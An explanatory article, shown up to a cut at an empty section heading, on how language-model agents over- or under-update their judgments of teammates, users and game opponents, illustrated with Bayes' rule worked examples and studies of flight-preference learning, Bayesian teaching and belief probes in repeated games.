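# How language-model agents over- or under-update their judgments of other agents

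## What it means to update a judgment of another agent by the right amount

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, and a language-model agent is a language model that can also act. Anthropic's developer guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs [large language models] autonomously using tools in a loop". The tools might let the program search files, run code, send messages or place a bid. Many of an agent's tasks involve someone else, such as haggling with a seller's agent, sharing a programming job with other models, playing poker against a person or taking advice from a user. To do these well, the agent has to judge its counterpart, meaning the other agent, human or AI, whose honesty, skill, intentions or private information affects what it should do next.

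An agent under-updates its judgment of another agent when it changes that judgment less than the evidence warrants, and over-updates when it changes the judgment more. To tell which has happened, researchers use probability theory to work out how much change the evidence warranted.

### A belief rebuilt from text

Unlike a person, a language model in ordinary use does not carry an impression of a colleague from one day to the next. Its weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same throughout an interaction, and it works out whatever it "believes" about a counterpart afresh from the text it is given, called the context. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who connect to Claude, describes the connection as stateless by default, meaning that the programmer's software sends the full conversation history with every request. (A newer option lets Anthropic's servers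 store the history for a short while.) Programmers can also write the earlier replies in that history themselves, so an agent's record of having trusted someone for twenty rounds may not have come from the model.

Long tasks complicate updating because a model can only take in so much text at once. When a conversation nears the limit, the software can have the model summarize it and start again from the summary. An agent can also keep notes in a file and read them back later. Anthropic warns that aggressive summarizing can lose details whose importance only becomes clear later. Suppose an agent shortens a log of three missed deadlines, one of them with a good excuse, to "this teammate is unreliable". It no longer knows how much evidence that judgment was based on, so it can't tell how much good work should overturn it.

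Text that accumulates in the context can change a model's answers substantially. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and queries about safety, and that Grok 4's shifted by 27.2% on political issues after it read texts from the opposing side. These were beliefs about morals and politics, not about other agents. A large shift is also not necessarily an error, because if the texts contained good arguments, perhaps the models should have moved that far or further.

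### Bayes' rule in odds form

The standard yardstick is Bayes' rule, and it is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4. The belief before a piece of evidence is the prior, the belief after it is the posterior, and the rule connects them in one multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

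Suppose an agent thinks there is a 20% chance that a new teammate is unreliable. The teammate then misses a deadline. Unreliable teammates miss 60% of their deadlines and reliable ones miss 20%, so the likelihood ratio is 3. The odds that the teammate is unreliable rise from 1:4 to 3:4, which is a probability of 3/7, or about 43%. The teammate is still more likely to be reliable than not, because reliable teammates are common enough to account for most missed deadlines.

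An agent that over-updates behaves as if the evidence were stronger than it is. If it squares the likelihood ratio, it multiplies the odds by 9 and reaches 69%. An agent that under-updates by taking the square root multiplies the odds by about 1.7 and reaches only 30%. Researchers often work with logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition, so squaring the ratio doubles the size of the step. The Bayesian reference is the belief an agent would reach by applying Bayes' rule exactly.

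Updating by the right amount requires knowing the likelihood ratio. Researchers can calculate it from the rules in a card game or a purpose-built experiment, but nobody can in ordinary teamwork. Asking a language model for the ratio directly seems to be a poor substitute. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that doing so in a forecasting system produced inflated weights that often pointed in the wrong direction. It worked better to have the model score separately how typical the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false, and then compute the ratio from the two scores.

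### Three faults that look alike

An agent that ends up with the wrong posterior may have started from the wrong prior. Suppose it assumes that half of all teammates are unreliable when fewer are. If it then sees behavior that is three times as likely from an unreliable teammate as from a reliable one, a correct update takes it from 50% to 75%. This agent needs a better estimate of how common unreliable teammates are. Telling it to react less to evidence would leave its prior wrong and make its updates too small.

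An agent may also start with a sound prior but update by the wrong amount, as did the agents that reached 69% and 30%. The posterior alone does not show whether the prior or the update was wrong. An agent that reports 69% may have squared the likelihood ratio, or it may have started at 43% and updated correctly. An experiment therefore has to record the agent's belief both before and after it sees the evidence.

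A subtler fault is to ignore how strong the evidence is. Suppose an agent could receive one of three pieces of bad news about the teammate: a slow reply with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, a missed deadline with a ratio of 3, or a false progress report with a ratio of 7.5. From a prior of 20%, the right posteriors are 23%, 43% and 65%. An agent that always multiplies the odds by 3 will report 43% in all three cases. Its average update is the right size, because the geometric mean of the three ratios is 3, so a researcher who looks only at averages will miss the error.

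People also misjudge how much evidence should change their beliefs. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) showed 500 participants a card from one of two decks and asked which deck it came from, varying how much the decks differed. Participants treated very weak evidence as if it were twice as strong as it was, and they gave strong evidence too little weight. The researchers suggest that people usually know which direction evidence should move their beliefs but not how far, so they fall back on a moderate reaction. An agent that reads "sorry, running a bit behind" from a teammate is in much the same position, because it can tell that the message is a bad sign but not how much it should lower its judgment of the teammate.

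Language models, too, can respond to differences in the strength of evidence and still update by the wrong amount. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) measured how well models' updates correlated with the updates that Bayes' rule called for. Larger models scored much higher on this measure, which had a correlation of 0.906 with the logarithm of model size. Yet every model in the study updated too little, for reasons the study does not settle.

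### Calibration is not the same as responding to evidence

Calibration means that stated probabilities match how often the claims turn out true. It is desirable, but an agent can easily be calibrated without learning anything.

In a hypothetical group of 100 teammates, 20 are unreliable, and the rates of missed deadlines are the same as before. On a single task, 12 unreliable and 16 reliable teammates will miss the deadline. Four agents judge all 100 teammates after that task. The last column gives the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability that a teammate is unreliable and the truth (1 for unreliable, 0 for reliable). Lower scores are better.

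| How the agent updates | Belief after a missed deadline | Belief after a met deadline | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 20% | 20% | 0.160 |
| Square root of the likelihood ratio | 30% | 15% | 0.145 |
| Bayes' rule | 43% | 11% | 0.140 |
| Square of the likelihood ratio | 69% | 6% | 0.161 |

The agent that never updates is perfectly calibrated, because it gives every teammate a 20% chance of being unreliable and 20% of them are. But its estimates are useless for deciding whose work to check. The agent that squares the likelihood ratio responds far more to the evidence, yet its Brier score is slightly worse than that of the agent that ignores the evidence. The two Brier scores alone don't reveal that one agent under-updates and the other over-updates.

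A real model can also score better than others while updating too much. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, gave models experimental results one at a time and asked after each for the probability that a biological hypothesis was true. Half the hypotheses were true, so always answering 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could tell likelier hypotheses from less likely ones, but their Brier scores were not significantly better than 0.25. The best score, 0.177, went to a version of the open model Qwen3 trained by the researchers for the task, but its updates were more than twice as large as the outcomes justified. These numbers are about biology and do not carry over to judgments of other agents, but a good aggregate score could hide updates of the wrong size there too.

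These studies define "slope" differently, so a slope below 1 can mean opposite errors. Igoe and colleagues measure how far the truth shifts for each unit of the model's update. Every model they tested had a slope below 1, which means it over-updated. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* measures how far the model moves for each unit that Bayes' rule prescribes, so the slopes below 1 that it reports mean under-updating.

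Some updating errors can be detected without knowing the likelihood ratio. A rational judge cannot expect its belief to move in a particular direction, because it should already have made any change it expects. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses this principle to test for belief entrenchment, a systematic tendency to update toward whatever one already leans to, regardless of the evidence. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, provide a test for beliefs that move too much. They proved that a Bayesian's beliefs must, on average, move only as much as uncertainty falls, where movement is the sum of the squared changes in belief and uncertainty is p(1 − p) for a belief held with probability p. If an agent's trust in a partner goes from 50% to 80%, back to 50%, up to 80% and back to 50% again, its movement adds up to 0.36 but its uncertainty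 has not fallen. One such path could be bad luck, but an agent whose beliefs regularly move this way is over-updating.

### When the latest evidence deserves more weight

If the trait being judged never changes, the order of the evidence should not matter. A missed deadline in the first week should count as much as one in the tenth, and an agent that gives the later one more weight has a recency bias.

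But counterparts do change. A bidder switches strategy, a partner who has cooperated for a while decides to defect, a careless teammate starts testing the code. Suppose a counterpart is either honest or dishonest and has a probability h of switching from one to the other in each round. An agent whose belief in its honesty is p should then, before it sees anything new, relax that belief to

p(1 − h) + (1 − p)h

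If p is 95% and h is 0.1, the belief falls to 86% after one round without new evidence and to 79% after a second. If h were only 0.01, the belief would fall to 94% after the first round, and old evidence would count almost as much as before.

This matters most when something bad happens. Let the counterpart do something ten times likelier from a dishonest agent than from an honest one. If its character is fixed, the belief in its honesty should fall from 95% to 66%. If it can switch with h = 0.1, the belief starts from 86% and falls to 38%. The same act, after the same record, leaves the agent on different sides of even odds. So the complaint that a model overweights recent moves needs a value of h behind it, and an experiment in which the counterpart secretly changes strategy rewards behavior that an experiment with a fixed counterpart would count as a bias. (The relaxation from 95% to 86%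 is also a predictable drift. The test for entrenchment assumes a fact that stays put.)

An agent can also over-update by counting the same evidence more than once. Five separate missed deadlines, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, multiply the odds that a teammate is unreliable by 243 and raise a 20% suspicion to 98%. But if one colleague sends the same complaint about one missed deadline five times, the last four messages are about as likely to arrive whether the teammate is reliable or not. Their likelihood ratios are close to 1, so the right belief stays near 43% after the first message. As *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* notes, multiplying the likelihoods of observations that depend on one another over-counts the evidence. An agent can make the same mistake with its own note that a teammate is unreliable, if it treats the note as evidence separate from the log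 it was based on.

Discounting all repeated messages by the same rule does not solve the problem. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats the examples in a model's context as evidence and finds that their combined weight is best described as growing more slowly than their number. If the weight grew with the square root of the number, for example, five messages would raise the 20% suspicion to 74%. The agent has to work out where the messages came from, because 74% is far too high if they are copies of one complaint and far too low if they report five separate failures.

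### Three ways to read a belief

A researcher has to find out what a model believes before comparing that belief with the Bayesian reference. "Belief" here means a probability that helps predict what the model does, with no assumption about an inner life.

The easiest way to measure an agent's judgment is to ask for it, but the stated belief is a measurement with its own error. Averaging such answers can also be misleading. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalyzes an experiment in which 240 people worked with an AI assistant, learned after each task whether the assistant had been right, and rated how likely it was to be right in future. On average, the ratings moved about half as far as a Bayesian benchmark (a slope of 0.49). But 67.3% of the ratings did not move at all, and the slope among the rest was 0.95, so the average describes hardly any individual rating.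 The unmoved ratings are hard to interpret because some people may have learned nothing, while others may have shifted their belief slightly and left the slider alone.

A researcher can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read a model's internal beliefs from its activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) takes a similar approach to tracking internal beliefs about opponents, and in repeated games such beliefs can be more accurate than what the model states. Training a probe requires labeled examples, however, so some of the knowledge may come from the labels rather than the model. A probe may also pick up information in the activations that doesn't affect what the model does.

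An agent's revealed belief is the one implied by a choice that uses its time or other resources. Suppose it takes one hour to check a teammate's work and four hours to repair bad work that slipped through. Checking saves time on average once the chance of bad work exceeds 25%, so an agent that checks appears to hold a belief above 25%. But this inference assumes that the agent weighs bad work as a four-hour loss. An agent that treats it as a ten-hour loss will check at anything above 10%. If that agent checks when it believes the chance is 20%, its caution about bad work will look like excessive suspicion of its teammate.

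In *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared models' statements with their choices without assuming how bad each kind of error would be. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, for a diagnosis. If the stated probability is the belief behind the choice, then knowing whether the patient actually had the condition should not improve a prediction of the choice based on that probability. It improved the prediction for all 16 combinations of model and medical dataset, including those with GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, by less than 1% in some cases and by 10 to 20% in others. A stated probability is therefore a usable but imperfect guide to what a model will do for many purposes, though it is worth checking for the task at hand. People are inconsistent too. *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?*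 (Wolff and Folli, 2024) starts from the finding that participants in experiments fail to choose the best response to their own stated beliefs more often than plausible error rates would explain.

### How people do on the same problem

The classic human experiments use bags of poker chips. A participant knows that one bag holds mostly red chips and the other mostly blue, sees chips drawn from one of them, and estimates the chance that it is the mostly red bag. In an example from Ward Edwards, who pioneered this work, one bag is 70% red and the other is 70% blue. After seeing eight red chips and four blue ones, most people put the chance at around 70 or 80%, but the correct answer is 97%.

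Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, ran three experiments of this type and found that people usually moved less than Bayes' theorem prescribes, which they called conservatism. The effect did not depend on the prior, and it was weaker when each chip was less informative. This weakening fits what Augenblick and colleagues found almost sixty years later. Their participants moved too much when the evidence was weaker than a 60–40 split, a range that, they point out, earlier experiments with a single two-way signal had never tested. People therefore tend to under-update on strong evidence but not on weak evidence, and much of the evidence in a counterpart's messages is weak. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) have since used the chip task to test language models in *BayesBench*.

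### Steadiness against responsiveness

An agent that barely updates is predictable, and no single message will change its judgment much, but it is slow to notice betrayal and slow to credit reform. Starting from a 20% probability that the teammate is unreliable, the agent that takes the square root of the likelihood ratio needs three missed deadlines before it thinks the teammate is probably unreliable. An agent that follows Bayes' rule needs two. The agent that squares the ratio needs only one, but it is just as quick to forgive, so a counterpart that has noticed this can easily exploit it by sending apologies.

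In principle, an agent that follows Bayes' rule doesn't have to choose between updating too little and updating too much. If a dishonest counterpart would apologize as readily as an honest one, even a warm apology has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the agent's belief. Completed work that the agent can test is harder to fake, so it should change the belief considerably. An agent that can't tell these two kinds of evidence apart will either update too much on talk or too little on results.

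When a mistake about another agent would have serious consequences, an agent can act more cautiously without changing its belief about that agent. Suppose it thinks a teammate is 20% likely to be unreliable, and bad work would take ten hours to repair. It should check the teammate's work, and it can do so while keeping its estimate at 20%. Raising the estimate to 69% would lead to the same check, but would also affect other decisions, such as whether to share information with the teammate or keep working with it at all.

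## Learning a user's preferences from choices

An assistant that books travel for someone has to infer some of that person's tastes from their choices, because people seldom spell them all out. A traveler who takes a cheap, slow flight over a fast, expensive one gives some evidence of how much they care about price and duration, though perhaps less than it seems. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using an experiment simple enough for a computer to calculate the correct update exactly.

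A language model plays the flight-booking assistant and a short program plays the user. In each of five rounds, the model sees the departure time, duration, number of stops and price of three flights and recommends one. It is then told which flight the user preferred, but never the preferences behind the choice. After each round, the researchers test the model on 100 new sets of three flights, in side conversations that give no feedback and are not added to the main one. Random guessing would get 33% of these right.

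Each simulated user has a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of the four flight features, whose values run from 0 to 1. A negative weight means the user likes low values, such as low prices, and a weight of 0 means indifference. The user multiplies each feature of a flight by its weight, adds up the results and picks the flight with the highest total. There are 625 possible sets of weights, but the researchers left out the one that is all zeros, which leaves 624.

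### The exact solution

The standard for comparison is a conventional program called the Bayesian Assistant. It begins by giving all 624 possible users the same probability. After each choice, it rules out every user who would have picked a different flight and divides the probability equally among the rest. This is Bayes' rule when a choice has probability 1 if it fits a user's weights and 0 if it doesn't. To recommend a flight, the program averages the remaining users' weights and uses the averages to score the new flights.

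Suppose that only price and duration matter and that each weight is −1, 0 or 1, which gives eight possible users. In the first round, flight A has a price of 0.2 and a duration of 0.7, B has 0.9 and 0.1, and C has 0.6 for both. In the second round, D has a price of 0.5 and a duration of 0.1, E has 0.3 and 0.5, and F has 0.4 and 1.

| What the user likes | Choice from A, B and C | Choice from D, E and F |
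|---|---|---|
| Cheap, short flights | A | D |
| Cheap flights of any length | A | E |
| Cheap, long flights | A | F |
| Long flights at any price | A | F |
| Short flights at any price | B | (ruled out) |
| Expensive, short flights | B | (ruled out) |
| Expensive flights of any length | B | (ruled out) |
| Expensive, long flights | C | (ruled out) |

If the user picks A, four possible users remain, each with a probability of 25%. Three of them like low prices and the fourth cares only about having a long flight, so there is a 75% chance that this user cares about price. The average weights are −0.75 for price and 0.25 for duration, so D scores −0.35, E −0.10 and F −0.05. The program therefore recommends F, which has a 50% chance of being right. If the user picks D instead, only one possible user remains, who likes cheap, short flights.

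### Results before any extra training

With all 624 users, the Bayesian Assistant's accuracy on the test flights rose from 58% after one round to 81% after five, while most language models improved far less.

| Assistant | After round 1 | After round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37% | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 38% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 37% |
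| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |

These models are old for late 2026, mostly dating from 2024. The number before the B in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters. One exception to the failure was Llama 3 70B, which improved by 13 points but needed five rounds to get as far as the Bayesian Assistant got in one. The human figures come from 720 people who advised 48 of the simulated users. The participants also improved significantly, but many seemed to fall back on simple rules such as choosing the cheapest flight.

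Qiu and colleagues then tried to improve Gemma 2 9B's accuracy without training it. The model scored 39% when asked to reason step by step and 36% when they replaced the flight descriptions with plain numbers. It was still at 37% after 30 rounds, though a model that learned slowly but steadily should have caught up with more evidence. The step-by-step result is weak evidence about newer models, because Gemma 2 had no special training in reasoning at length.

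### Why the recommendations did not improve

A flat curve could mean that a model learns nothing from the choices, learns something but does not use it, or keeps a fixed assumption about what people want. Google Research's summary of the project, *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, supports the third explanation. It reports that models without specific training often fall back on heuristics, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

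Some evidence supports this. For every user in the experiment there is another with exactly opposite tastes, so a fixed assumption that fits one user will be wrong for the other, and average accuracy will be close to chance. Gemma's accuracy also fell by about 10 points for each unit of distance between the user's weights and the preferences Gemma had assumed before seeing any choices. The Bayesian Assistant, which starts with no such assumption, showed no comparable fall.

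But a fixed assumption cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers also asked 500 people to state their preferences and choose flights. On tests built from those stated preferences, Gemma was at first more accurate than the trained versions or the Bayesian Assistant, probably because people's tastes are fairly predictable. Its accuracy then declined over the rounds. It would have stayed level if Gemma had ignored the choices, so seeing them must have made its recommendations worse.

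To test whether the models had learned more than their recommendations showed, Qiu and colleagues asked them to rate the user's preference for each feature from 1 to 5. They then fed these ratings into the Bayesian Assistant's rule for picking flights. Gemma's ratings led to the right flight 48% of the time, against 37% for its direct recommendations. The gain was similar for Llama 3 8B (47% against 38%) and GPT-4.1 Mini (50% against 42%), and somewhat smaller for Gemini 1.5 Pro (57% against 51%). Since no fixed set of ratings could do much better than chance across all 624 users, these four models must have learned something from the choices. Qwen 2.5 7B's ratings led to the right flight only 34% of the time, so there is no sign that it learned anything.

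In the most informative test, Gemma didn't have to learn the user's preferences. The researchers gave it the Bayesian Assistant's conclusions about the user in words, and its recommendations were still only 38% accurate. When they asked Gemma for ratings in the same setting and applied the outside rule, accuracy was 62%. The wording may not have been ideal, but Gemma evidently had trouble using known preferences to choose between flights, which better updating alone would not have fixed.

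In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) trained probes to read the user's preferences from Gemma's activations while it was making a recommendation. They found almost no trace of those preferences in the untrained version, which seems to conflict with the 48% from the ratings. Gemma may work out the user's preferences when asked about them but not when it has to pick a flight. The probes could also have missed beliefs stored in a more complicated form.

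Gemma's flat curve therefore reflects two faults. Its stated beliefs under-update, since 48% is far below 81%, and its recommendations don't use some of the information in those beliefs. Recommendation accuracy alone could not have separated the two faults.

### Training on educated guesses

Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on chosen examples, helped far more than any change to the instructions. Qiu and colleagues wrote ten five-round conversations for each of the 624 users and used them to train the three smallest models. In one version of the conversations, the assistant always recommended the flight the user wanted. In the other, it recommended the Bayesian Assistant's guess, which was wrong about 40% of the time. Training on these guesses, which the researchers call Bayesian teaching, worked better. With it, Gemma, Llama and Qwen reached 76%, 75% and 68% accuracy after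 five rounds, compared with 61%, 62% and 53% when trained on the right answers.

The small example above suggests why a model learns more from guesses that are sometimes wrong than from right answers. After the user has picked A, the right answer in the next round is F for two of the four remaining users, D for one and E for one. Training on right answers therefore pairs the same conversation with three different answers, and the model can't tell from the text which to expect. Bayesian teaching always pairs it with F. With unlimited examples, a model trained on right answers could learn that F is the most common answer and recommend it too. With a limited number, the guesses teach more clearly how to get from the evidence to the best recommendation.

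The errors themselves don't help. When the researchers trained Gemma on right answers with 40% replaced by random wrong ones, it reached only 45%. The method also works when the Bayesian Assistant starts from an incorrect prior. Gemma reached 71% when trained on guesses from a version that began with Gemma's own assumptions about users, and 66% when that version began with the opposite assumptions.

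Tsvilodub and colleagues found that the two kinds of training also leave different beliefs inside Gemma. After Bayesian teaching, Gemma's recommendations matched the Bayesian Assistant's 84% of the time, compared with 69% after training on right answers. The researchers then applied the Bayesian Assistant's rule to the beliefs their probes had read from each version. Agreement rose by only 2 points for the version with Bayesian teaching but by 9 for the version trained on right answers, so the latter had encoded more about the user than its recommendations showed.

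They also overwrote part of Gemma's activations with a pattern typical of users who strongly like or dislike some feature, and checked whether its recommendations changed when they should and stayed the same otherwise. A model that never changed its answer would score 50% on this test. Gemma scored 77% after Bayesian teaching and 52% after training on right answers. So Bayesian teaching seems to give Gemma better beliefs and also make it act on them. The evidence that it makes models act on their beliefs is weaker outside Gemma, since the same intervention had less effect on Llama and almost none on Qwen.

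Neither version of Gemma showed recency bias on this task, since shuffling the earlier rounds made no significant difference to their accuracy. But the version trained on right answers looks overconfident. On average, it gave a probability of 72% to the flight it recommended, while Qiu and colleagues measured its accuracy at 61% on slightly different tests. For the version with Bayesian teaching, the figures were 74% and 76%.

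### How far the skill carries over

The training conversations covered all 624 users, so the flight results alone don't show that the models learned a general skill. Qiu and colleagues therefore tested the same models, without further training, on two other tasks. One used hotels described by distance from downtown, price, rating and level of amenities. The other used real products from an online shop. These products had long descriptions, and the users wanted things such as a machine-washable shirt. The table gives accuracy after five rounds.

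| Task and model | No extra training | Trained on right answers (flights) | Bayesian teaching (flights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, Gemma | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Hotels, Llama | 41% | 56% | 65% |
| Hotels, Qwen | 36% | 48% | 59% |
| Shopping, Gemma | 54% | 61% | 73% |
| Shopping, Llama | 59% | 63% | 70% |
| Shopping, Qwen | 43% | 66% | 69% |

The shopping result matters more, because an exact Bayesian program would be hard to write for that task. Bayesian teaching also beat training on correct answers in shopping, although the difference was not statistically significant for Qwen. Models trained directly on shopping conversations did even better, at 81% to 84%.

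In all these tasks, however, the model watches someone choose and then predicts their next choice. Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, tested transfer between less similar tasks. They used a Bayesian program to train Llama 3.1 8B on three puzzles in which the model has to ask its own questions. In one, it asks a simulated user to compare pairs of films and then recommends a new one. Training raised its score on this puzzle from 50 out of 100, about what random picks would get, to 90. But when they trained the model on two of the puzzles and tested it on the third, it did no better than the untrained model. The success with hotels and shopping is therefore poor evidence that Bayesian teaching would help a model judge whether a poker player is bluffing, for example.

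In the film puzzle, Llama showed the same gap between knowing and choosing that Gemma had with flights. When Llama learned only to copy the program's questions and recommendations, it found the user's favorite film 8.5% of the time. It had gathered much of the information it needed through its questions but failed to work out the answer. When it also learned to write down its estimate of the user's tastes and a score for each film before recommending one, it found the favorite 34.5% of the time.

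The Bayesian Assistant over-updates on real people's choices because it treats every choice as certain evidence. The 500 human participants chose the flight that fitted their stated preferences only about 60% of the time, and a single choice that conflicts with a user's true preferences can make the Bayesian Assistant rule out those preferences for good. With such users, its beliefs are no longer the right standard for judging other models. The models that had learned from it predicted the participants' choices better than it did. Gemma with Bayesian teaching also beat it in simulations where users picked a worse flight 10% to 60% of the time.

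### Preference learning in models of 2026

Tsvilodub and colleagues tested only small, older models, as did Li and colleagues. Qiu and colleagues left open whether Bayesian teaching would help larger models or those trained to reason. Studies of leading 2026 models have used other tasks.

For *JARVIS-Bench*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected daily logs from 42 people over 28 to 44 days and filled the gaps with synthetic events. They had 54 models predict each person's answers to 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences. With no information about the person, the models averaged 34.8%, compared with 25% for guessing, so general assumptions about people helped a little. With the full log, the average rose to 47.2%, and the best model reached 55.0%. When a profile of the person and a vague summary of their survey answers were added, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 73.2%,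 the highest score in the study. Leading models clearly learn from behavior. But there is no Bayesian reference for how much a model should infer from a month of someone's life, so nobody can tell how much of the remaining error comes from under-updating and how much from logs that don't contain the answer.

*PersonaChatBench* (2026) points to a different weakness, choosing before there is any evidence. Its simulated travelers state their preferences in conversation, and the models record their choices of flights and other bookings. Only 2.0% of the 9,821 choices that models recorded after their first reply were wrong, so these models seem to have little trouble applying known preferences, the step Gemma failed at. But of the 50 choices that models recorded in their first reply, 18 were wrong. Many of these errors came from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which recorded a flight in 19 of its 67 first replies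 and got 11 of them wrong. In one case, it booked a $280 Southwest flight before the traveler had stated any preference, but the traveler wanted American Airlines and lounge access.

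## Identifying an opponent's strategy in repeated games

The simulated travelers in the flight task always chose the flight that suited them best, so one choice could rule out many possible preferences. A single move in a repeated game usually provides weaker evidence. An opponent who plays A 63% of the time and one who plays it 28% of the time will both sometimes play A, so a player must combine evidence from many rounds to tell them apart.

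Jan Sobotka, Mustafa Karabag and Ufuk Topcu tested how well language models identify an opponent's strategy in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* They used Llama 3.1 70B, from 2024, and two models from 2025, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. Most of their tests used a repeated matrix game, in which two players choose A or B at the same time and a table gives the points for each combination. The opponent chose its moves at random with fixed probabilities, regardless of earlier rounds.

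The other two games are more complicated. In an enlarged version of Kuhn poker, three players each hold one card from a deck of 20 and bet for up to three rounds, and the highest card still in play wins. In The Chameleon, three players know a secret word and a fourth, the chameleon, does not. Each player gives a one-word clue, then everyone votes on who the chameleon is.

In one version of the matrix game, the right update is known because the prompt includes the opponent's two possible types and how often each type plays each move. For example, type 1 might play A 28% of the time and type 2 63% of the time. Type 2 is then 2.25 times as likely as type 1 to play A, and type 1 is 1.95 times as likely as type 2 to play B.

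### Internal and stated beliefs

To read the models' internal beliefs, Sobotka and colleagues recorded each model's activations just before it chose a move. They then trained linear probes, which compute little more than a weighted sum of the activations, to recover the hidden facts of the game, and tested them on games not used in training. To get the stated beliefs, they gave the model the same text and asked it about those facts.

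The internal beliefs were more accurate in four of the five tests: how often the opponent played each move, an opponent's poker card, the identity of the chameleon, and the matrix game's Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither player would gain by being the only one to switch). The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, where the researchers had to use a cruder, untrained readout of the activations.

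To check how much of this came from the probes' own training, the researchers trained a similar linear predictor on the record of the game instead of Llama's activations. It did almost as well as the probe at estimating how often the opponent played each move. Estimating those frequencies only requires counting, so the probe's success there is weak evidence about what Llama had computed. But the predictor did no better than chance at identifying the opponent's type or the equilibrium, so for those the probe must have relied on computations Llama had already done.

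Both kinds of belief became less accurate as the opponent became harder to identify. When each type had one stated strategy, the probes for the larger models identified the right type more than 75% of the time. Accuracy fell below 65% when each type had one strategy for "red" rounds and another for "blue" rounds. It was sometimes close to chance (50%) when the prompt gave only each type's payoffs and the model had to derive the strategies from them.

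Yet in that last version Llama chose the best move 94% of the time and Qwen3 86%, more often than in the easier versions. Perhaps they responded directly to the moves they had seen, without first identifying the opponent's type. If so, a model can play well against an opponent it has failed to identify, at least when the opponent is this simple.

### Measuring the direction and size of updates

To assess the updates themselves, Sobotka and colleagues adapted the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, or BCC, which *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* had introduced. It compares two quantities for every update:

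observed change = log(odds after the move) − log(odds before the move)

warranted change = log(likelihood ratio of the move)

The BCC is the correlation between them across many games. The slope of a regression line through the same points measures the size of the updates, and a slope below 1 here means under-updating.

Suppose a type 1 opponent plays A 80% of the time, a type 2 opponent plays A 40% of the time, and both otherwise play B. An agent starts with a 50% belief that it faces type 1. If the opponent plays A, that belief should rise to 67%, because type 1 is twice as likely as type 2 to play A. If the opponent then plays B, the belief should fall to 40%, because type 2 is three times as likely as type 1 to play B.

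| Agent | Belief in type 1 after A | Belief after B | Correlation | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows Bayes' rule | 67% | 40% | 1 | 1 |
| Always takes half the right step | 59% | 45% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Always takes twice the right step | 80% | 31% | 1 | 2 |
| Erratic (two games) | 80% in one game, 50% in the other | 80% in one game, 10% in the other | 0.7 | 1 |

The correlation cannot separate the first three agents, because each moves in the right direction and in proportion to the evidence. The slope does separate them. But it gives a perfect 1 to the erratic agent, which in one game takes a double step on A and ignores B, and in the other ignores A and takes a double step on B. Its average step is right, and it still ends at 80% and 10% on identical evidence. Only the correlation exposes that. (The example pools two rounds to stay small. The researchers calculate both numbers separately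 for each round, over hundreds of games.)

In the early rounds of the matrix game, Llama's internal beliefs moved in the right direction and by about the right amount, with a slope near 1. The slope then fell below 1, and it declined similarly in the other models and games. The BCC for internal beliefs also fell, to less than half its starting value by round 10 of the matrix game and by the third turn of poker and The Chameleon. Stated beliefs started out less coherent than internal ones and also got worse.

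The results from poker and The Chameleon warrant more caution. The rules don't specify how likely a player with a 17 is to bet ten chips, so the researchers used the probabilities that the playing model gave to each action as the likelihoods. A model could fall short of this standard simply because it did not know how its opponents bet.

The study does not establish why updates shrink, but part of the reason may be that the models' beliefs stop short of certainty. With the 28% and 63% types, ten typical moves from type 2 justify a belief of about 93% that the opponent is type 2, and one more A should raise it to 97%. A model that stays at 93% gets no credit for that round, though it is only four points off. Such under-updating does little harm when the model has already identified the right type but a lot when the first few moves were misleading, and the slope does not distinguish these cases.

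The decline also appears in newer models, and in the beliefs models state as well as those measured with probes. GPT-5 (August 2025), Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026) and GPT-5.4 mini (March 2026) were asked for their beliefs about the opponent's type. Correlation and slope fell for all three as the game went on, but more slowly for GPT-5 and Claude, which reasoned in writing before they answered.

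### First and last moves

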